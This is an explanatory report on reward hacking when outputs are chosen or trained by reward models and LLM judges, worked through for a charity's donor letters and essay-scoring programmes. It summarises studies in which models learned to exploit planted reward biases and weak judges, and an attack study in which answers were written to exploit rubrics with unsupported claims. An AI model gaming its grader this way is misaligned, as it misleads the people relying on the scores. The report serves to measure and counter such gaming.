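Wang and colleagues controlled the cause of reward hacking by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on an LLM judge's score plus a half-point bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature, which was a particular word, a layout, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They tested each feature on an instruction-following task and a health task. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exceptions were blessings in the instruction-following task and layout in the health task.

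How soon the model starts exploiting a feature seems to depend on whether, early in training, the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. In the instruction task, the rewarded word was slightly more common in successful answers than in failures, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was rarer in successful answers, and exploitation began only at step 478. Apparently, when good answers are more likely to contain a feature, rewarding quality also makes the feature more common. Six runs are too few to establish this, and the two runs without exploitation might have developed it with more training. But the runs show that a surface feature won't necessarily become dominant just because the judge rewards it.

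### Overrated winners

E-rater overrated many essays by language models before anyone selected among them. In the scores that Zhong and colleagues report, it gave every GPT-4o essay at least a 5, while human raters gave 39% of them a 4 or lower, so it overrated at least that share. It could have underrated only the essays that human raters gave a 6, which were 6.5% of the total. For Gemini's essays, the same reasoning gives at least 29% overrated and at most 6.5% underrated.

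Selection adds the winner's curse to this general overrating. The prediction that winning scores will be too high follows almost automatically if the scorer makes random errors, and the experiments by Khalaf and colleagues and Yu and colleagues are consistent with it. Wherever true quality falls while the proxy score rises, the scorer must be overrating the winners more and more. None of these studies has yet confirmed this with a direct human count of inflated scores. The professional writers who judged the best-of-20 edits ranked them rather than scoring them on the reward model's scale, so we can't tell from their rankings how many winning scores were too high.

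An LLM judge applying a rubric can be too generous even to an untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's judgments with the majority view of the three frontier models. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. On science answers, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. GPT-OSS-120B made far fewer mistakes, but it also wrongly credited criteria more often than it wrongly rejected them.

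Training then exploited the judge's mistakes in giving credit. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three frontier models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. When trained with the weak medical judge, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern as the original 7-billion-parameter model.

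Part of that rise may have occurred because the model ran out of real improvements, which increases the share of new credits that are mistaken even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. The measure also ignores cases where the judge became too strict. But the weak judge's average reward kept climbing after the frontier models' scores had levelled off, so on balance it increasingly overrated the answers during training.

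### Agreement on ordinary outputs

E-rater's scores for the ten language models would look excellent in a conventional check. E-rater ranks the models by average score in the same order as the human raters, except that GPT-4o and Gemini swap the top two places. Their human averages differ by only 0.11 points, which could be chance. But e-rater barely distinguished between essays by the same model, as GPT-4's essays showed earlier. An engine that ranks models very well can therefore be nearly useless for choosing between one model's drafts.

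The gap Landesberg found between overall and within-prompt correlation is a milder version of the same problem. Choosing among the best drafts is also difficult because their scores tend to be similar. On the reward model built by Chakrabarty and colleagues, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts 80% of the time when the scores differed by more than three points, but only 55% of the time when they differed by half a point or less.

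If twenty edits have scores with a standard deviation of one point, the best is on average 0.46 points ahead of the second best. The model's choice between those two is then barely better than chance, even though it agreed with writers on 66% of all pairs. Much of its disagreement with writers is harmless, since texts with similar scores often have similar quality. The disagreement is harmful when an edit scores highest because of a serious flaw.

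Agreement can also drop sharply when the task changes. Skywork, a widely used reward model, picks the better answer 93% of the time on a general benchmark. On the writing pairs Chakrabarty's team assembled, its accuracy was 60.5% (guessing gives 50%). On the story test by Xia and colleagues, it found the best of four stories 31% of the time (guessing gives 25%).

The reward model that had chosen well among edits scored 24% on that test, no better than chance. It was trained on short passages by other models, which may explain the failure. Errors in the test's labels may also have contributed, because four language models proposed most of the labels before people checked the results. Either way, the professional writers' approval of that reward model is not a good reason to use it on a different kind of text.

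The rubric training experiments show that a grader can agree fairly often with better graders and still give a lot of undeserved credit. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the frontier models on 83% of the medical criteria. Suppose those models accept 30% of criteria, about the starting model's rate. GPT-4o-mini rejects 6.8 percentage points of what they accept and accepts 10.3 points of what they reject, so it accepts 33.5% in total, and 31% of its credits (10.3 / 33.5) are wrong. A developer who saw only the 83% would expect about one credit in six to be wrong on ordinary answers, rather than nearly one in three. By the end of training, all three frontier models were rejecting about two in three new credits.

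A second LLM judge may not detect the problem. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, rewarding self-praise in the instruction task cut the model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the same model's score rose slightly, from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had happened to learn habits that this evaluator rates highly.

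### Stock forms

Language models have recognisable habits even before selection. Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier to tell one model's essays from human ones using only seven e-rater features, such as error rates and word length. It was between 95% and 99.5% accurate, depending on the model. GPT-4, Gemini and GPT-4o also wrote essays that were closer to each other in meaning than those of most older models. The team takes this as a sign that these three models kept to the question, which is reasonable because every essay in a comparison answered the same one.

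Best-of-N can make a model's habits, such as the compliments to donors in the attack example, more common among the winning drafts. This prediction is untested, because none of the best-of-N experiments was designed to measure how much the winners resemble each other. Testing it would require only the drafts and their scores.

Stock forms do spread under training. Once the model in the study by Wang and colleagues discovered a planted bias, its use of the feature usually increased by at least 40% within 100 steps. Layout was the exception. When asked directly, the model could produce the required layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, so it probably had to learn the form before it could repeat it. Similarly, a template helps only test takers who can memorise it.

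The planted biases made convergence easier than it would normally be. Each one gave a fixed bonus for one simple feature, whereas a real judge has many weaker preferences that may conflict. The human comparison of stories by Li and colleagues doesn't establish whether the stories converged, because people judged them in pairs. A reader who prefers each of 300 stories to its rival may still find them repetitive when reading them together.

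### Patches

Replacing the weak judge with a stronger one helped more than any other fix in the rubric experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues found that it cut undeserved credits to about a seventh. The remaining mistakes were of the same kinds, such as accepting half-met requirements or answers that were merely on topic, and occurred in nearly the same proportions. The stronger judge also couldn't correct flaws in the rubric. It applied the checklist more accurately, but the answers still became longer and less correct.

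For best-of-N, Yu and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that looked unusual to the reward model. They built the penalty from ordinary answers to school mathematics problems. On new problems of that kind, accuracy at N = 512 was only 1.5 points below its peak, compared with 7.7 points without the penalty. On the varied reasoning problems, it still fell by 7.5 points, about half the drop without the penalty. The penalty worked best on the kind of text used to build it, much as a template detector works best on known templates.

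Earlier attempts to retrain reward models against their biases also partly succeeded. Every repair has therefore helped but left some of the problem in place, which matches the modest version of the prediction.

The essay record also suggests that people will find a new trick once testers block the old one. Pearson saw this each time it released a new template detector. The training experiments don't test that prediction, because each run kept the same judge throughout. The mix of mistakes hardly changed during those runs, but nothing pushed the model toward new tricks while the old ones still worked. A proper test would block the most common trick partway through training and record what the model did next.

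## Choosing how many outputs to draw and how to pick among them

Published experiments don't show how many drafts the charity can choose from before selection stops improving its letters. The charity has to find out with its own model, scorer and raters, and the most direct way is to have the raters rate the letters it would send at each value of N.

### Rating the winners

Suppose the charity takes 100 past appeals as prompts and compares N = 1, 4, 16 and 64. It generates and scores 64 drafts for each prompt. The first draft serves as the random single draw, and the winner for each larger N is the highest scorer among the first N drafts. Each time N increases, the previous pick remains the best a quarter of the time, so the raters read about 325 different letters instead of 400.

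Two people rate each letter on a six-point scale, in random order and without seeing N or the proxy score. They should judge the letter as a whole and not just apply the scorer's rubric. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the same three models preferred the trained answers when they judged with the rubric but the original answers when they judged without it. At three minutes a reading, the ratings take about 33 hours.

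The error bars depend on how much the drafts and ratings vary. If the drafts are half as varied as GRE issue essays, true quality has a variance of .185 and the average of two ratings has an error variance of .13. The difference between two letters then has a variance of 2 × (.185 + .13), or .63, and a standard deviation of .79. Over 100 prompts, the 95% margin is 1.96 × .79 / √100, or about 0.15 points. It is slightly smaller when two values of N often share a winner. The results might look like this:

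| N | Average rating | Gain over a single draw | Gain over the previous N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | – | – |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.25 ± 0.13 | 0.25 ± 0.13 |
| 16 | 3.92 | 0.42 ± 0.15 | 0.17 ± 0.13 |
| 64 | 3.84 | 0.34 ± 0.15 | −0.08 ± 0.13 |

Quality rises until N = 16 and then levels off or dips. The charity should stop at 16, because going to 64 would gain at most about 0.05 points for four times as many drafts. It would need nearly 600 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of 0.08, but the choice of 16 doesn't depend on whether the drop is real. The charity should still read the winners at N = 64, because the scorer is probably making larger mistakes near the top of its ranking. With a correlation of .55 between score and quality, the bell-curve formula predicts a gain of 0.13 from 16 to 64, which is more than the data suggest.

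The same ratings also show how common a rare flaw could be. If none of the 100 winners at N = 16 contains an invented quotation, the charity can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such winners do. If a draft with an invented quotation always beats drafts without one, the charity can be equally confident that fewer than 0.2% of all drafts contain one. To learn as much from random drafts, it would have to rate about 1,600 and find no invented quotations.

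An average can also hide harm to one kind of letter. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with deliberate errors to select a robot's actions. Across 60 tasks, the robot finished safely 43.8% of the time at N = 1 and 47.0% at N = 75. But on one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, safe completion fell from 34% at N = 30 to 14% at N = 50. The researchers picked this group because it showed the problem, so the drop may be exaggerated. The charity should still plot flood appeals and library appeals separately if it has enough of each.

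### Comparing the remedies

If quality falls at a large N, the simplest fix is to use a smaller N. Other methods change how the charity picks among the drafts or scores them.

| Method | Failure it addresses | What it leaves | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller N | Rare drafts with undeserved top scores | Faults in ordinary drafts | None |
| Soft best-of-N | Too much trust in the top score | Faults throughout the ranking | A setting to tune |
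| HedgeTune | An N that is too large | The scorer's errors | Drafts with both proxy and true scores |
| Pessimism | High scores for unfamiliar text | Familiar faults | A second network |
| Several scorers | Quirks of one scorer | Shared biases | More scoring |
| Length control | Undeserved credit for length | Tone, flattery and formatting | A few hundred human ratings |
| A specific rubric | Vague or inconsistent standards | Whatever the criteria omit | Writing and testing criteria |

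### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N picks a draft at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so it sometimes returns a draft other than the top scorer. The parameter λ sets how much the score matters. At λ = 0 every draft is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. For example, four drafts that score 63, 69, 71 and 77 have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. If the scores are converted to standard deviations from the mean, λ = 1 gives the drafts probabilities of 4%, 13%, 19% and 64%, while λ = 3 gives the top draft a probability of 97%.

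The formula gives little protection against an extreme score. If one flawed draft scores 4 standard deviations above the average of fifteen ordinary ones, the formula with λ = 2 picks it about 96% of the time. Using percentiles instead of raw scores limits the effect of outliers. With 16 drafts and λ = 5, the top-ranked draft then has a 26% chance of being picked, however high its score.

But ordinary best-of-N with a smaller N can give almost the same result. If scores follow a bell curve, this version of soft best-of-16 picks drafts that average 0.96 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for ordinary best-of-4. If 1% of drafts have a flaw that always ranks first, both methods send a flawed draft about 4% of the time. Soft selection is more useful when the drafts already exist, or when the charity wants to adjust selection pressure in finer steps than changing N allows.

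Khattar and colleagues tested soft selection at N = 75 with three kinds of simulator error. The settings they highlight raised safe completion by 4.3, 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points over ordinary best-of-N. Each kind of error needed a different setting, and they measured the gains on the same runs they used to compare settings. With 600 runs per setting, chance could explain differences of this size. They did not test a smaller N, which might have done as well.

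HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a set of drafts with both proxy and true scores to find the turning point, the N at which average true quality stops rising. It ranks the drafts by proxy score and calculates how the average true score of the chosen draft changes as N rises. A higher N makes high-ranking drafts more likely to be chosen and all others less likely. At N = 16, the dividing line is the 94th percentile (e^(−1/16) is about .94). The turning point is where the drafts that become more likely are no better, on average, than those that become less likely. The same approach can find the best λ for soft best-of-N.

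One set of rated random drafts can be used for every N, but few of them rank high enough to be informative about large N. For estimating average quality, M rated random drafts give about as much information as M × (2N − 1) / N² rated winners. A thousand random drafts are equivalent to about 121 winners at N = 16, 31 at N = 64 and 8 at N = 256. HedgeTune makes sense if the charity already has ratings from validating its scorer. Otherwise, rating winners directly takes fewer ratings.

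HedgeTune also assumes that quality has at most one turning point. In experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, when a scorer was at odds with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection. They suggest using an LLM judge or a more expensive reward model to supply true scores. For letters, this would find the N that gets the highest scores from the second model, which may favour the same features as the first. Yu and colleagues criticise the approach for improving little on ordinary best-of-N, which fits the comparison with best-of-4.

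### Penalising unfamiliar drafts

The penalty for unusual answers that Yu and colleagues tested is a form of pessimism. It relies on a small network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network does this well for familiar text and badly for unfamiliar text, so the size of its error measures unfamiliarity. The new score is

proxy score − λ × prediction error

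Training the network requires prompts and the model's own answers, but no human ratings. Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as scoring the draft again. The method needs access to the reward model's internal workings, so the charity couldn't use it with an LLM judge that only returns scores.

On school mathematics, the penalty raised the highest accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6% and prevented most of the later decline. The penalty sometimes worked better without the reward model's score. On the varied reasoning problems at N = 512, choosing the most familiar answer gave 22.1% accuracy, compared with 11.0% for combining familiarity with the score and 1.7% for the score alone.

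These results may not carry over to letters. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the penalty favoured a short, correct answer in the required format over a long, wrong one. For a donor letter, the most familiar draft may just be the most conventional. The penalty would also do nothing about compliments that appear in 30% of drafts, because the network would have learned to predict them. Better training doesn't necessarily help, since networks that reproduced the representations more accurately were worse at detecting unusual answers. The charity would have to choose λ by having people rate the winning drafts.

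*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another cautious variant, with a theoretical proof that it removes reward hacking. According to the paper, the method may be too conservative in practice.

### Combining several scorers

Averaging scorers cancels the errors that differ between them. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

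n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) created ten judges by prompting each of five small open models in two styles. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at .56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

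*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models as judges on three sets of questions about what a text implies, taking the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges. Their majority vote beat the best single judge by 0.2 percentage points on one set and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the others. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli used the same answers to pick it and to score it. The charity would need human ratings to know which judge to trust.

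In the earlier example of similar drafts, true quality had a variance of .25 and the scorer's error a variance of .56, so the correlation between score and true quality was .55. Suppose the charity instead averages five equally good scorers that share half of their error variance. The error variance falls to .34 and the correlation rises to .65. Adding more such scorers could never raise the correlation above .69. If the five scorers' errors were independent, it would be .83.

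Averaging judges' scores doesn't remove shared biases, such as a tendency to overrate confident claims. Disagreement between judges likewise reveals their individual errors but not the ones they share, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking in both reranking and training but didn't eliminate it. Combinations worked better when the models' training differed from the start rather than only in the final stage.

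Mixing very different judges can help. On one benchmark, Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a group of six leading ones. The group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and the accuracy of its majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, three of the leading models on their own reached 93.3%. On a second benchmark, the mixed group was the most accurate.

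The charity could also weight scorers by how well they predict human ratings. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines models and scorers with weights fitted to true scores. With a Qwen2 model on school mathematics, fitted weights gave 64.2% accuracy and equal weights gave 56.0%, but the best ordinary best-of-N method already reached 63.2%. When Khattar and colleagues fitted weights for safety and task progress, results improved for some tasks and worsened for one kind of simulator error.

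Whatever the combination, the charity shouldn't count each judge's vote as a separate piece of evidence. In simulated comparisons of 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant difference 79% of the time when they counted votes, but 52% when they counted pairs. Likewise, the sample size for the test of N is 100 prompts, not 650 ratings.

### Removing the credit for length

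*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for answer length in a benchmark that ranks models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to a reference model's. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method, a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting that difference to zero estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from .93 to .98.

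That result concerns the ranking of whole models, but the charity can apply the same idea to drafts. In the earlier example of four letters, the scorer gave 6 extra points per 100 words when the human rating stayed the same. Subtracting those points gives the following scores:

| Letter | Human rating | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 200 | 60 | 48 |
| B | 3 | 300 | 66 | 48 |
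| C | 5 | 300 | 74 | 56 |
| D | 5 | 400 | 80 | 56 |

The corrected scores match the human ratings. If the charity used the regression on length alone, it would subtract 10 points per 100 words and penalize good letters for being long. Letter D, which readers rated 5, would then tie with letter A, which they rated 3. Noisy ratings also make the undeserved credit for length look larger than it is, so the charity should check the correction by having readers rate the letters that win under it.

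As *RM-Bench* (2024) points out, AlpacaEval's correction deals only with length, so it leaves any bias towards confidence, flattery or bullet points uncorrected. The charity could add those features to the regression, but it can correct only for features it has measured.

### Writing a rubric that is hard to exploit

A rubric can prevent some biases by specifying what the judge should look for. For example, "Gives a result from the charity's records" is easier to check than "Uses evidence well", which leaves the judge to decide what counts as evidence. A polished sentence without a result shouldn't satisfy the first criterion. Each criterion should contain one requirement, because judges often give full credit when an answer meets only half of a compound criterion.

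Adding a rubric doesn't always improve a judge. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote criteria after seeing only the question, and its accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. When it could also see sample answers, it wrote better criteria and its accuracy reached 66.8%.

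They then improved the rubrics in several steps. If more than two of eight sample answers met a criterion, a model split it into narrower ones. They discarded overlapping criteria and any that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and gave less weight to correlated criteria. Accuracy rose to 73.3%. On a large set of human preferences, which is closer to judging letters, the gain was smaller, from 67.1% without a rubric to 73.7%. Comparing strong and weak models could remove a useful criterion if that criterion catches a fault more common in stronger models, such as polished prose with little content.

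The charity can apply the first step to its own drafts. If all sixteen mention a beneficiary, that criterion can't help choose among them, but asking whether each letter explains what changed for the beneficiary might. The rubric should also give real weight to what a letter must avoid, unlike the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied.

Even a specific criterion can reward a false statement. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics on requests that no honest answer could fully satisfy. One request asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the supplied evidence included no prevention trials. A model wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", wrongly treating missing evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

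Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. For each rubric, another model wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, and a third model scored it. The attack succeeded if the answer made an unsupported claim and scored at least as high as the honest answer. It succeeded on 8–26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric, and on 36–98% of 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty. Rubrics that followed a prepared list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited on those 45 tasks, but the program that checked for violations used the same list.

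Telling models to reward faithful use of evidence helped somewhat. On the difficult tasks, the attack success rate fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6-sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5, though chance could explain the first two drops. The measured rate also depends on which model checks the answers for violations. It was 33%, 67% or 76% on the same set of attacks with three different checkers.

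Best-of-N selects among drafts that weren't written to exploit the rubric, so the charity should expect a lower failure rate. But if the rubric rewards a figure for how many people each donation helps, and the charity has no such figure, any draft that invents one gains an advantage. The charity should give the judge its records, credit drafts that leave out unsupported figures, and reject outright any draft with an invented figure.

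Training offers many more chances to exploit a fixed rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stayed comparable. The idea is that a trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is missing.

One study trained models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured quality with a stronger judge. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% late in training. Dropping about half the rubric's criteria raised the late average to 57.4%. On medical questions, the gain was two points. Dropout rates of 30–50% generally worked best, while 60% was slightly worse than no dropout. Putting more weight on the criteria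 that best separated the answers did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Similar criteria can undermine dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria together. But even with dropout, the average late in training was still about 10 points below the peak reached without dropout, so stopping training at the right time would have helped more. In best-of-N, the model doesn't learn from the selection, so dropout would only make the score noisier.

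### A decision guide

For routine letters, where a poor choice does little harm, the charity can generate as many drafts as its test supports and send the one with the highest score. If a false claim could damage the charity or mislead donors, it should use the score only to make a shortlist. A person could read the top four of sixteen drafts, check their facts and choose one.

The human rating budget determines how much the charity can test.

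| Ratings available | Reasonable approach |
|---|---|
| None | Use N = 4 and have someone read the winner before sending it |
| About 200 | Compare N = 1 with N = 16 on 50 prompts, with a margin of about 0.2 points |
| About 650 | Compare N = 1, 4, 16 and 64 on 100 prompts |
| 2,000 or more | Also use HedgeTune, correct for length and test different kinds of letter separately |

With no ratings, N = 4 is a compromise. If scores follow a bell curve, it provides 58% of the gain from N = 16. If drafts with some rare flaw always win, it also has about a quarter of the risk of sending one. Any change to the scorer or the selection method calls for a new comparison of winners, ideally on new prompts.

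If the charity trains its model on the score, it can't use a safe N for selection to work out how long training can safely continue. It should save versions of the model during training and have people rate their letters blind, alongside letters from the original model. It should then keep the version after which ratings stop improving. Rubric dropout and a more accurate judge may delay a decline in ratings, but people still need to check for one.

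Between rounds of human rating, a diagnostic from Mahmoud and colleagues can help show when to look more closely. It takes answers the model wrote with the rubric in view and measures how much less likely the model would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In their four main training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. The diagnostic can't detect a flaw in the rubric, so a model could keep improving by this measure while its letters got worse.

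## Checking selected outputs in operation

A comparison of winners at different values of N covers only the letters the charity had at the time. Once the charity starts sending selected letters, it needs to check whether they are still good without paying someone to read them all. Testing programmes have the same problem with scoring engines they don't fully trust, and they handle it by choosing which essays a person should read.

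### The check score on the GRE

Under the GRE's rule, as Wendler and Bridgeman described it in 2014, one trained rater gives an essay a whole-number score, and e-rater separately gives it a score with decimals. If the two scores differ by half a point or less, the human score stands. Otherwise ETS discards e-rater's score, a second person reads the essay, and the essay gets the average of the two human scores. For example, a human score of 4 stands if e-rater gives 4.4. If e-rater gives 4.8 and the second rater gives 5, the essay gets 4.5.

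Before this rule, two people read every essay. ETS expected the rule to require a second reading for about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays, which would cut total readings by more than a quarter.

The loss of accuracy was small. Bridgeman studied 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice, and used ratings from one sitting to predict the final score from the other. The prediction was within half a point for 72.9% of people with one reader per essay, and for 76.6% with two. One reader checked by e-rater reached 75.5%, or about 70% of the benefit of a second reader. Averaging one reader's score with e-rater's was most accurate, at 77.7%, but e-rater's errors about particular groups of candidates would then have affected the results.

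The charity could use a second judge, from another developer, to check its winners. If each judge's scores correlate .55 with true quality and their errors are independent, the bell-curve model predicts that the second judge will rate about 29% of winners below the average draft. A person could read those winners, which would on average be only about 0.45 standard deviations better than an unselected draft, compared with about 1.2 for the rest. The check is less useful if the judges share biases. Averaging the two judges' scores works better for choosing the letter, as it did for ETS, but a large gap between the scores is still a good reason to ask a person.

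### Flags for unusual text

An advisory flag marks a text as too unusual for its automatic score to be reliable. In the GRE evaluation, ETS used flags for excessive repetition, irrelevant text, inappropriate length and an excessive number of problems. Together, the flags caught 96% of the issue essays and 93% of the argument essays that human raters had scored 0, while sending only about 1% of issue essays and 3% of argument essays for a second human score.

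Many essays that score 0 don't address the question, which makes them easier to detect than fluent essays with little to say. For example, e-rater flagged none of BABEL's nonsense essays.

A flag can also pick out the best work. E-rater's length limit used to be 800 words. When ETS examined the essays that exceeded it, most had between 800 and 1,000 words, and of those, 35% of the issue essays and 74% of the argument essays had earned the top score of 6. ETS raised the limit to 1,000 words. The charity should therefore send flagged letters to a reader rather than reject them automatically.

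The charity should base most of its flags on features of the text, since every winner has a high score, whether or not it deserves one. It can use unselected drafts to set the limits. For example, it could flag any winner longer than 99% of unselected drafts. If length is unrelated to the score, this will flag about 10 of every 1,000 winners, give or take 6. If it flags 30, selection is favouring long letters.

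Averages can reveal changes too small to notice in a single letter. If scores and lengths follow bell curves, the winners of best-of-16 will be longer than unselected drafts, on average, by 1.77 standard deviations times the within-prompt correlation between length and score. With a correlation of .2, that is 0.35 standard deviations. Some of this difference may reflect better letters. The charity should record the difference when it validates the scorer and investigate if it grows.

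### The Texas hybrid

In Texas's state school exams, the automated scoring engine's score is usually final. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers about 9.7 million answers to 24 reading and writing questions. Cambium built the engine and also documented its performance. The engine scored every answer. People also scored 28.2% of the answers without seeing the engine's scores, and in those cases the human score was final.

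People scored three groups of answers. About 9.6% of all answers were a random sample for checking both the engine and the raters. Another 2.3% were unusual, for instance because they contained many words missing from the engine's training data, or because the engine's two models gave scores more than a point apart. The third group, 16.4% of all answers, were low-confidence answers. Cambium used a formula to predict whether the engine's score would match a person's, and sent raters the tenth least likely to match. The group exceeded a tenth of all answers because Cambium refitted the engine on that spring's answers a few days after the exams ended, and both versions of the engine selected answers.

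The table gives average results for the 16 short-answer questions.

| Sample | Exact agreement, engine and human | Exact agreement, two humans | Weighted kappa, engine and human | Weighted kappa, two humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87% | 85% | .86 | .82 |
| Low confidence | 73% | 79% | .61 | .69 |

On the random sample, the engine's scores matched human scores slightly better than two people's scores matched each other, though an expert had already settled some of the disagreements in the human scores used for comparison. On the low-confidence sample, the engine matched human scores less well than a second person did. The formula was therefore sending people answers that needed a human score, even though people also found those answers harder to score. For the eight essay questions, kappa between the engine and human scores was .81 to .92 on the random sample and .38 to .76 on the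 low-confidence sample.

The charity can adapt low-confidence routing to its own needs. An exam board needs the right score for every candidate, but the charity can send either of two nearly tied drafts, so a small gap between the top two scores is no reason to call in a reader. It would be more useful to predict from earlier audits which selected drafts readers are likely to find no better than an unselected one.

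The Texas engine automatically gave a 0 to about 10% of essays, mostly because they had fewer than nine words or consisted largely of text copied from the exam. It did this before the random sample was drawn, so no person checked those zeros. Most were probably correct, but the agreement figures don't include them. If the charity uses filters to reject drafts before scoring, someone should also read a few of the rejected drafts.

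Early results can also be misleading. Cambium refitted the engine using the human scores available at the time, and most were for answers on which two raters agreed. Disagreements probably took longer because an expert had to resolve them. The charity should wait for all the ratings in an audit, or the difficult letters will be missing.

### What rescoring complaints can show

Texas school districts have challenged many of the scores. In 2025, Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for human rescoring and 35% of the scores rose, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Statewide, scores had changed on about 28% of the roughly 21,600 tests submitted by then. Like the 2026 figures, these percentages are too high to be error rates, because districts choose which tests to submit and pay $50 if the score stays the same, and rescoring can't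 lower a score. State officials pointed out that the raised scores were a tiny share of all tests. They made up about 0.2% of more than 3 million tests, but that isn't a reliable error rate either, because nobody rescored most of the other tests.

Complaints can still help identify which essays to check. Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring. Scores rose on 85% of them, and nearly 40% gained at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. In the 2024 random sample, the engine had done about as well on third-grade essays as on those from other grades. Districts may simply have been good at choosing which third-grade tests to submit, or the engine may have scored answers to that year's question badly. Human rescoring of a random sample of that year's third-grade essays would help determine which explanation is right.

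NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system* reports that superintendents objected in 2024 to a rise in zeros, which the state attributed to a new rubric. In the random sample, human raters gave a 0 for ideas more often than the engine did in all eight grades. In fifth grade, they gave it to 47% of the essays, and the engine gave it to 38%. This is good evidence against blaming the engine for the zeros it gave by ordinary scoring, but it doesn't cover the automatic zeros.

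The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 campuses in Arlington received higher scores in December 2025 after rescoring, and that some rose from an F to a D. The Texas Tribune reports that about 27,200 students gained credit in a manual review in September 2026, but that the engine had scored none of the answers involved. These were brief typed responses, and reviewers might, for example, accept "ferst" for "first".

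Texas has also begun to choose essays for rescoring by what is at stake. Since December 2025, a student's reading and writing essay has automatically gone to a person for rescoring if the student is one point short of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A state law requires this for some tests from 2027–28, according to the agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. The rule helps students whose scores are slightly too low, but it doesn't look for scores that are too high. The charity should focus on scores that are too high, because overrated letters are the ones it sends. Its readers should start with letters to major donors.

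### An audit with a budget

Suppose the charity sends 1,000 selected letters a month, each the best of sixteen drafts. Its flags mark 20 of them, and a person reads those before they go out. The charity picks 50 of the other 980 at random and generates a seventeenth draft for each from the same prompt, without scoring it. Two people each rate both letters without knowing which one the scorer chose. They also rate ten old letters that already have reliable ratings, mixed in with the rest. If a reading takes three minutes and readers cost $30 an hour, the month's audit costs $360.

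| Check | Letters | Readings | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged winners | 20 | 20 | 1 | $30 |
| Random winners and unselected drafts | 100 | 200 | 10 | $300 |
| Old letters | 10 | 20 | 1 | $30 |
| Total | 130 | 240 | 12 | $360 |

Reading every winner once would take 50 hours and cost $1,500, and it still wouldn't show whether selection was improving the letters. That requires comparing winners with unselected drafts. With the variation assumed in the test of N, one month's audit of 50 pairs measures the gain from selection to within about 0.22 points, and three months of audits measure it to within about 0.13. If the gain was 0.42 points at validation, one month is usually enough to show that it has disappeared, but a fall to 0.21 might take longer to notice.

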